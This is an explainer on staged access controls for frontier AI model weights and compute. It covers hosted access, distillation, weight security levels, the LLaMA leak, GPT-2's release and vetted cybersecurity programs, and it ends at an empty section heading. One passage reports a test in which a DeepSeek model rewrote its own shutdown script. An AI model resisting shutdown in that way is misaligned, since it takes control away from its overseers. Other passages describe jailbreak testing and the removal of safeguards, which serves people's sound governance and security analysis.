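# Staged access controls for frontier AI model weights and training compute

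## Weights, hosted access and compute

Staged access controls are rules for opening a powerful technology in steps, each wider or deeper than the last, with a condition on every move to the next step. In artificial intelligence, they cover the most capable current models, called frontier models, and the computing power needed to train them. A company might let a few dozen vetted organizations use a new model, sell access to the public some months later, and never let the model's files leave its machines. A government might permit exports of one generation of AI chips and hold back the next. The party that grants access is the supplier, and the party that gets it is the recipient. Either can be a company or a state.

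### What it takes to make and run a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. During training, the network works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. The weights hold what the model has learned, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on publishing weights, puts them at the center of the debate over openness. They are stored as a large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and suitable computers can run or alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

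In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki summarizes how developers make a frontier model. They build a large computer, use it to train a model on a huge unsorted body of data, then draw out particular abilities with further techniques. In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalize bad ones. During this second stage, a model learns to solve science problems, write code and act as a helpful and harmless assistant, as Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests therefore comes largely from the second stage. That tendency is stored in the same weights as the model's abilities, so anyone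 who has the weights can try to train it away.

Pre-training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The industry calls processing power compute, whether a developer owns the chips or rents them from a data center. The final training run is only part of the compute bill, because many experiments come before it. According to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

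Some of that money pays for running models, or inference. Answering one question costs very little compared with a training run, but users ask a great many. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and the other half to serve around a billion users. At the end of that year, OpenAI had access to computing power equivalent to roughly 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip. A recipient who obtains a model's weights but only a handful of chips can study the model and run it for a small group, but would need far more chips to serve a country.

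Training a capable model takes know-how as well as chips and money, so two developers with identical data centers can end up with quite different models. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. He also said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms.

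### Who can grant or deny it

A developer that keeps its weights secret decides alone who may use the model, within the law. That control is fragile because the weights are a file, which is very easy to copy. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) center their case for controlling hardware on the difference between chips, which are physical objects, and data, algorithms and trained models, which are easy to share and can be used by many people at once. A supplier can withhold chips, an official can count them, and a large cluster draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. A small number of firms also dominate key steps in designing and making chips, so governments with authority over those firms have unusually few places where they need to apply pressure.

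Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from companies like these, so each is both a supplier of models and a recipient of compute. SpaceX trains its own models and also rents capacity to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google.

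### Three meanings of "access"

People who speak of access to AI may mean using a model, holding its weights, or having the compute to train another.

Hosted access means using a model that stays on the provider's computers. The user sends a request through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another, and receives an answer. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to the deliberate use of this arrangement. The developer lets people use a system without handing it over, restricts what they can do with it, and stops them from modifying or reverse-engineering it. The provider can watch for misuse, close accounts, and keep its model safeguards in place. These safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a hosted model from helping with dangerous tasks.

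A recipient who holds the weights is not bound by the controls on hosted access. Weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download are called open weights, but a developer can also give a copy privately to a single customer or government. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that nobody can recall open weights after release, that their safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run them where no one is monitoring. A recipient who buys or rents compute gets chips that can train or run a model, but not the model itself.

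In one intermediate arrangement, a provider lets customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on their own examples) without showing them the weights. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, therefore ask which part of the model a grant of access covers, what the recipient may do with that part, and who the recipient is. They also caution that a user with access to one component can sometimes extract information about another.

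In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small project that used this technique. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, a hosted model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to train Qwen2.5-72B, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had already published. This account comes from The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records.

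In this case, each form of access partly substituted for another. The researchers used o1's answers in place of its weights, which OpenAI kept private. Alibaba's published weights saved them a pre-training run and most of the compute they would otherwise have needed. Alibaba had produced those weights with compute and know-how, a route open to anyone denied a copy of an existing model. If OpenAI had closed the account the next day, the university would still have had the 10,750 examples on its computers.

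Distillation is only a partial replacement. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and because it needs a teacher model, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing one. It also requires chips, especially at scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

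Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with those developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China trails the United States by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if it could not follow closely behind American work. The difference of about seven months is an upper limit on distillation's contribution, because it also includes the effects of published techniques, espionage and ideas that spread between companies.

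### Staged access and its neighbors

Staged access means granting access in ordered steps, with a condition for moving from one to the next. Each step widens access by admitting more recipients or deepens it by giving the same recipients more. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) describes a widening version, in which outside auditors and expert red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) get access before the general public. One developer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed deepening access by publishing research papers first, then opening an API, then releasing the weights.

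A gate is the condition for moving to the next stage of access. Anthony Barrett proposed one in a comment that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) quotes in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. He proposed that a developer planning to publish weights should start with secured or hosted access, and go further only after enough time has passed without substantial harm and there is sufficient confidence in its risk management. This gate is sensible but rather loose, because someone, usually the developer, still has to decide how much time is enough and which harms are substantial. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators administer its tiers.

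A fixed schedule is a poor way to control the release of model weights, because each date arrives whatever the research has found. Only a condition that might not be met gives the supplier a reason to stop. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) defines staged release as release over a predetermined period and illustrates it with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019, smallest first, while studying possible harms. A supplier can also lose the choice of when to release. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

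A developer refuses access when it declines to grant a further step but leaves earlier grants in place, and withdraws access when it takes back what it has already granted. For example, a developer that sells a bank hosted access but turns down its request for the weights has refused. If the developer then closes the bank's account, it has withdrawn access. Kembery and colleagues urge companies to publish their criteria for "roll-forward, roll-back, and non-release decisions." These roughly correspond to gates, withdrawals and refusals, although non-release also covers a model that is never released to anyone.

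Several other arrangements resemble staged access:

- A one-time license settles the matter in a single decision, with no later step in view. A license can serve as a gate inside a staged scheme, and NTIA considers government approval of that kind.
- A ban offers no steps and no condition that the recipient could meet. Anthropic's policy of not selling Claude in China works this way for customers there.
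- A rollout staggered for capacity admits users in batches because the supplier is short of chips. Anthropic announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more compute from SpaceX. What had changed was the supply of hardware, and nobody needed to learn anything about the model's risks first.

A capacity rollout and a staged release look the same to someone on a waiting list. Telling them apart requires asking what finding would make the supplier stop expanding access.

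### Why suppliers stage access

The main reason to stage access is to learn how a model behaves in use before more people can use it. Tests before release do not reliably predict this, and some models now distinguish a test from real deployment, so some of the evidence has to come from actual users. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected set of businesses on a hosted model, where the developer can update or shut down every running copy with little disruption. If something goes wrong, fewer people are affected. However, carefully chosen customers do not behave like the public, still less like criminals, so this stage can miss problems that appear with wider access.

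Staging can also give defenders a head start. If software maintainers get access before attackers to a model that finds vulnerabilities, they can repair the flaws while few others are able to find them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. But the head start is temporary, and defenders have to use it to install repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, which suggests that defenders can expect about that long before anyone can download a comparable tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI in the end.

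Both reasons assume that the supplier can stop. The central worry about staged access is that each step makes the next one harder to refuse, so the gates would only delay full access.

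## Which forms of access can be taken back

A provider can end hosted access by closing the account, but a downloaded model keeps working as long as its holder has a computer that can run it. Developers grant access in at least eight forms, which the table lists from least to most permissive.

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the supplier can still monitor, patch or stop | What the recipient keeps after a cut-off |
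|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff run, study and alter the model | Everything, as long as staff follow the rules | Know-how, and any copy an insider has taken |
| Outside evaluators | Test the model before release, sometimes with safeguards off | Scope, duration and logs of the tests | Test results |
| Hosted access for vetted users | Send requests, sometimes with fewer restrictions than the public | Use by each named customer; patches and closure at any time | Outputs |
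| General hosted access | Send requests after signing up | The same, with less certainty about who the user is | Outputs |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train an adapted version on their own examples | The training examples and the adapted version, which the supplier can delete | Their examples and the outputs |
| Weights in a secured third-party facility | Run the model on machines that someone else guards | Use, patches and shutdown, while the locks hold and the host cooperates | An encrypted copy, or a working one if the locks fail |
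| Weights licensed to named holders | Run and alter the model out of the supplier's sight | Only what the contract and the courts can reach | A working copy, unless the holder deletes it |
| Open weights | Run, alter and pass on the model, whoever they are | Nothing on existing copies | A working copy and every altered version |

The table ranks forms of access by how much control is lost, not by how dangerous they are. A security firm with early hosted access to a strong model, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, can probably do more harm than a member of the public with an old open model.

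An outside auditor may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can easily withdraw their early access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore suggests that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access.

### Hosting and possession

A provider loses the most control when someone else obtains a working copy of its model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a host can monitor, patch and shut off a model it runs, but not a copy that a recipient has downloaded. Hosted fine-tuning is safer because the provider keeps the model. A customer may manage to weaken the model's safeguards through fine-tuning, but the provider can detect this and close the account.

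Someone who downloads a model's weights does not get the safeguards, such as filters, that run on the provider's servers. In November 2026 Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model did so 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

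A provider can also withdraw a hosted model from all users at once. When Anthropic retired two older Claude models in June 2026, every application built on them had to switch models or stop working, while organizations running open-weight models on their own machines did not face this risk, as AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains. That month Anthropic also disabled its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models worldwide after a US export directive. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) contrasts this episode with the loss of control over published weights.

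Once a supplier has handed over a model's weights, the only decision it has left is whether to hand over the next model. Refusing matters a good deal to a recipient who needs the best model available, because the old copy will fall behind. But refusing doesn't remove or limit any dangerous ability the old copy already has.

### Outputs that train another model

Distillation complicates this distinction because the recipient never touches the weights. White House officials have accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to help make its own model, Kimi K3. Moonshot had not publicly responded when it published K3's weights in July 2026, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. If the accusation is right, Moonshot used hosted access to copy some of Fable's ability into weights that anyone can now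 download.

Closing Moonshot's accounts would only have stopped new answers. A supplier that hosts its model keeps control of the model but cannot recall what it has already produced. This is also true of harmless outputs, so a bank that loses its account keeps the code the model wrote for it. The supplier loses less through distillation than it would if the customer had a copy of the weights, because distillation only partly replaces the model and the supplier has a chance to notice the traffic while the copying is under way.

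### A locked facility abroad

Suppose a developer installs its weights in a foreign data center for a government that wants the model on its own soil. The developer encrypts the file, keeps the key at home, and lets the machines decrypt the weights only while they check in. To withdraw access, it stops supplying the key. (The United States adopted and then dropped an export control on closed weights in 2025.)

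Running an encrypted model in a data centre that someone else controls still formally counts as hosting. But the encrypted weights stay in the data centre after access is cut off, and the chips must use the decrypted weights whenever the model runs. Whoever controls the data centre can try to extract them, so whether access can be taken back depends on how strong the security is and who is attacking it.

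Nevo, Karpur and colleagues give the standard scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organization RAND. They define five security levels by the attacker that a developer could expect to keep out:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professionals who make a moderate effort or attack whatever is easiest.
- **SL3:** organized cybercriminals and insiders.
- **SL4:** ordinary operations by the most capable states.
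- **SL5:** those states' top-priority operations.

The report covers 38 distinct ways to steal weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. At the lower security levels, much of the work is reducing the number of copies and the number of people who can get near them. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own laptops and other hardware, though developers will probably confine them to data centers. SL3 adds protection against a developer's own employees, who may have authorized access.

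The top levels require different buildings and machines, with networks cut off from the outside world, hardware that runs a model without exposing its weights, and a physical cap on how fast data can leave. The cap works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, so copying them through a link limited to one megabyte a second would take just over 16 days. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn the highest level into requirements for data centers. Ordinary hosting may not meet them. SecurityWeek reports RAND's view that current methods probably cannot secure future models that have to interact with the internet.

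Someone also has to make developers pay for these controls. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compare four ways to raise security across the industry. They expect only government-enforced standards to defend against state attackers, though these would also burden companies most. They rate self-regulation lowest for security.

The host government is the most likely attacker of the facility abroad. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists armed break-ins and military takeover among the threats to AI systems, along with bribery and extortion of staff. A host government may need none of these, since it can send in the police. If the threat is a criminal gang, a supplier should be able to withdraw access to a facility at SL3 much as it could with hosting. SL3 offers much less assurance against the host state, which has the most reason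 to try to break in after a dispute, when the supplier is also most likely to cut off access. Unless the facility meets SL5, the supplier should plan for the possibility that withdrawal will fail.

Even perfect access controls on model weights would not protect the know-how that people hold and that documents and code record. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

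### Licensed copies and the LLaMA leak

Meta tried licensing weights to named holders in 2023. On February 24 it announced LLaMA, four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, nearly all of which are weights. It wanted researchers without large computing resources to be able to study such models. Meta (2023) offered copies under a noncommercial license to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry, and approved applicants case by case.

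The arrangement lasted a week, until someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan on March 3. Copies then spread through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another. The link covered the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. Meta's spokesperson defended sharing models with researchers so that they could help evaluate them.

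Meta could have canceled the leaker's license, but that would not have affected the people who now had the files and had never signed anything. Even a small risk per holder makes a leak likely when there are many holders. If each of 200 holders had an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 87%. Vetting lowers the risk per holder, but a research community needs many holders.

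Later in 2023 Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 to businesses as well as researchers. License terms on its open models have been hard to enforce too. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which their license forbade. Most open-weight developers have since stopped trying to choose their users. By mid-2026, according to AI Central, Google, Alibaba, OpenAI and others had adopted standard licenses with few restrictions, and Meta was the exception among major labs with Llama.

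### GPT-2 and release in steps

OpenAI had taken another approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated unusually coherent text for its time. It restricted the size of the model that people could download, but not who could download it. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company feared fake news, impersonation in email and automated abuse on social media. Some researchers considered this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review, which also reports that OpenAI adopted the term "staged release" only in May.

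OpenAI used the intervals for research. Four institutions studied the full model before its release, and OpenAI published the legal agreement it had drawn up for sharing models. The results were mixed:

- Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, so the last step added little.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.
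- OpenAI's own detector recognized about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had said that a usable detector would probably need at least 99.9%.

Two of those three findings were reasons for caution. OpenAI released the full model anyway, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also acknowledged that motivated groups could build such a model themselves. More than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and larger language models came out before November. OpenAI said it finished the sequence partly to give others a test case of a complete staged release.

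GPT-2's staged release showed that a developer can learn things between steps, but not that a developer will stop, because OpenAI never said how much misuse would be too much, and by the end stopping would have achieved little. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes the episode as the start of OpenAI's retreat from fully open releases. The company published no further language-model weights until 2025.

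Developers that stage releases today usually do so by changing how users get access to the model. Moonshot, for example, offered K3 as a hosted model before publishing the weights. Hosting a model first gives the developer time to observe it in use. Releasing smaller versions first, as with GPT-2, could not offer this, because observing a small model reveals little about a larger one. But publishing the weights is irreversible, whatever steps come before it. The developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 eventually pulled it after the discovery that it could produce child sexual abuse material, but Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes that copies still circulate.

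### Proposals for staging open weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published the most detailed policy so far for deciding whether to release a model's weights. Approval to host a model no longer covers releasing its weights, which now requires separate approval. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. It makes separate comparisons for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

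DeepSeek classes a model weaker than the best open one in a given area as L1 and can release it under standard procedures. If a model matches or beats the best open one, it is L2, and DeepSeek must compare it with a set of red lines, reduce the risks, consider a phased rollout and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people. A model that matches the leading closed systems is L3, and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that its weights stay private unless documented evidence shows that the model is far enough below the red lines. DeepSeek tests every candidate without its server-side filters, as a downloader would run it. The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek does not promise to publish its full analysis for the top tier.

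Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, used a similar comparison for its open-weight model Inkling. It ran its own tests, had four outside organizations attack the model, and trained a copy further to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. For stronger models, the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) proposes intermediate stages, including monitored hosted access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders. Access would widen only when the evidence supports it.

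Comparing a model with what people can already download makes sense for a single release, since withholding a weaker model prevents little. Over many releases, though, the standard drifts. Whenever any developer releases the weights of a stronger model, some models that would have been L2 become L1 and skip the red-line analysis, even though nobody has decided that the new level is safe. No single company, including DeepSeek, can control that drift. The red lines for L3 are more stable because they do not depend on what competitors have published.

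Most developers do less than this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four of the paper's proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. The Manhattan Institute's October proposal, *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, would let American developers cooperate on security with protection from antitrust law if they agreed to publish capable weights on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

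Other proposals would verify the person downloading. *Beyond the Binary* suggests that when a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers should be able to download it. This approach is modeled on biomedical archives such as UK Biobank, which check researchers before sharing sensitive data. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would allow some downloads in its middle tier, subject to registration and identity checks, but none of frontier models.

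The objection to gated downloads is that verification does not cover what happens after the download. A researcher with an approved copy can alter it, cheaply remove its safeguards and pass it on, and so can everyone who receives it later. Safety tests on the original are weak evidence of how these altered versions behave. MAIAM makes this argument against open frontier weights, but it also applies to MAIAM's own gated downloads. Verification still has some value, because it reduces the number of people who first receive the weights and may discourage a careless one. But the LLaMA leak showed that licensed copies can become public, so a developer should license a copy only if it could tolerate that copy being published.

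*Beyond the Binary* also proposes sandboxes, in which researchers experiment on a model without receiving the raw weights. The researchers have less freedom to take the model apart, and the supplier can still shut the experiment down.

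## Access for vetted users

Identity checks work better for hosted models than for downloadable ones. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both used such checks to give some users capabilities, mostly in cybersecurity, that they withheld from everyone else.

Cybersecurity is a hard case because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. A security team may write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to test whether a flaw in its own software is dangerous. A thief would write much the same code. The developer can rarely tell from the wording of a request who is asking, so it has to check who the user is.

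### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic kept the model from the public and initially offered it only to selected organizations, under a program described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in their systems, as would more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. That makes about 50, although Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) counted only about 40.

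Anthropic picked the members rather than inviting general applications, though maintainers of open-source software could apply through a separate program. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The announcement did not include an end date for a partner's access, grounds for removal or rules on logging. Anthropic promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days.

Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It planned to release later models of similar capability once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It would test those safeguards first on a less capable model.

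On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries without waiting for that gate. They had to meet its security requirements before getting access, and many came from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. It also acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards good enough for general release.

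### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI let the public use its main model and relaxed the safeguards for people who passed a check. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February with an automated identity check for individuals, while a few organizations got more permissive models. On April 14, a week after Glasswing, it announced an expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users willing to undergo further verification could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyze compiled programs without their source code, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026).

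By May the program had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- Standard GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered to help check for vulnerable versions.
- GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access wrote the exploit, along with a vulnerable server to try it on, but would not attack a live address.
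- GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and broke into a test server to show that it worked.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, and did not expect it to be much more skilled. Verification therefore mainly gave users a model that refused fewer requests. This makes an approved account worth stealing, and from June 1 OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection.

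In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and two access tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. The new model outperformed OpenAI's other models on every security task the company reported, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. Some of that lead may come from the new model refusing fewer tasks, since a model that refuses a task also fails it.

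Approval for one model does not carry over to the next. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol, but users need Daybreak Red to relax them on GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval on top of Red, according to OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI routinely refuses approved users the next level of access without revoking the access they already have. These limits can change, however. In November, OpenAI was working on extending relaxed safeguards on an earlier Astra model to Blue users, and by the end of the month it had done so for those in organizations that also held Red approval.

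### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

On June 9, a week after writing that adequate safeguards did not exist, Anthropic released the same underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards sent flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing members received Claude Mythos 5, which did not have the cyber safeguards (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*).

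Anthropic wrote on June 2 that safeguards needed to be both strong and precise. Dianne Penn, one of its product heads, then told Axios (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026) that Fable 5 was deliberately conservative and would block some legitimate security work. Within a week, Anthropic seems to have given up some precision in order to release the model.

Apart from a suspension that June, Anthropic has kept the split between Fable and Mythos while adjusting what Fable can do. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, programmers using the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cyber safeguards than with Fable 5. Fable still sends research biology requests to weaker models. Biomedical researchers can apply for Mythos through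 a Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government and which relaxes only the safeguards for their field. Version 5.2, released in November 2026, keeps this arrangement, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same starting price for Mythos as for Fable.

This design lets Anthropic open a single task to the public without opening the rest, but it relies entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to organizations it chose, whereas any Fable customer can attempt a jailbreak, a way around the filters that separate Fable from Mythos. Anthropic had two outside organizations test Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated attacks against them. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

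Anthropic's cheaper models are also gaining dangerous skills. On one of the company's cybersecurity benchmarks, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored 67.6%, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's vetting program therefore also covers the Opus and Sonnet models.

### What the companies check

In October Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted cyber access with three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table lists them alongside OpenAI's two tiers.

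| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults, organizations and governments | For individuals, identity, a paid plan and a physical security key; for organizations, their security work and intended use | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organizations | A separate application with stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber |
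| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Photo ID or business registration, the applicant's security work, and secure login for organizations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Professional evidence, such as certifications or credit for a published flaw; background checks on staff | Authorized attacks and exploit development |
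| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | An in-depth review with the US government, and authority to test the systems concerned | Attack tests on power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |

Applicants can get into the lower tiers quickly. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days, which leaves little time to investigate applicants. Organizations attest to many of their own security controls, although Anthropic's software enforces some rules, for example by blocking login keys that last longer than seven days. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. Those reviews should take two weeks but were running late because of high demand.

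An honest applicant can still fail vetting. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) mentions the risk that someone diverts an organization's access or that a government compels the organization to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Some organizations have a zero data retention exemption, which means the provider does not store their data, and they can keep this exemption in the vetting program. This is a weak point because the provider has little to examine if it later suspects an approved customer. Anthropic plans to fix this by storing the data on the customer's own cloud systems and running automated monitoring there, with the customer doing any human review by default. OpenAI does not include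 zero data retention with Daybreak approval, and customers who have it separately must set up an additional safety process before using GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Approval normally covers only work on the customer's own systems, and a firm that serves clients without further permission can lose access. Users can also lose access if they don't meet new security rules. Individuals already in OpenAI's program needed a physical security key by October 1 to keep their access, and Anthropic will tighten the login rules for Defense Access on December 15.

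An early grant of access made a later one easier to get for Glasswing members. They move into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, while newcomers to that tier face the review with the US government.

### Gates for wider access

Both companies tied wider access to evidence. Anthropic's condition was safeguards that reliably block misuse. OpenAI expected access to broaden as it got better at verifying users, limiting them to approved purposes and monitoring for misuse. These conditions are sensible, but neither company published a threshold for meeting them or named an outside judge, so it would be hard for anyone else to show that a company had widened access too early.

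None of the fixed dates in these programs automatically admitted more people. The June, October and December deadlines tightened the conditions on existing users, and Anthropic's 90-day period was for a report.

Neither company made wider access depend on a rival's release, whereas DeepSeek compares a new model with what people can already download. Competition still mattered, though, because Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A supplier that believes this has a reason to give defenders access before its own evidence is complete, since its lead shrinks while it waits for better safeguards.

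Both companies also extend the benefits to more people without giving them direct access to a permissive model. In June OpenAI began letting vetted security vendors use GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access in products for their customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Anthropic followed in August with security scans that run on Mythos 5. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that this is much less risky than direct access, which seems right as long as the product confines the model to its task. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves.

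### Failures of vetting

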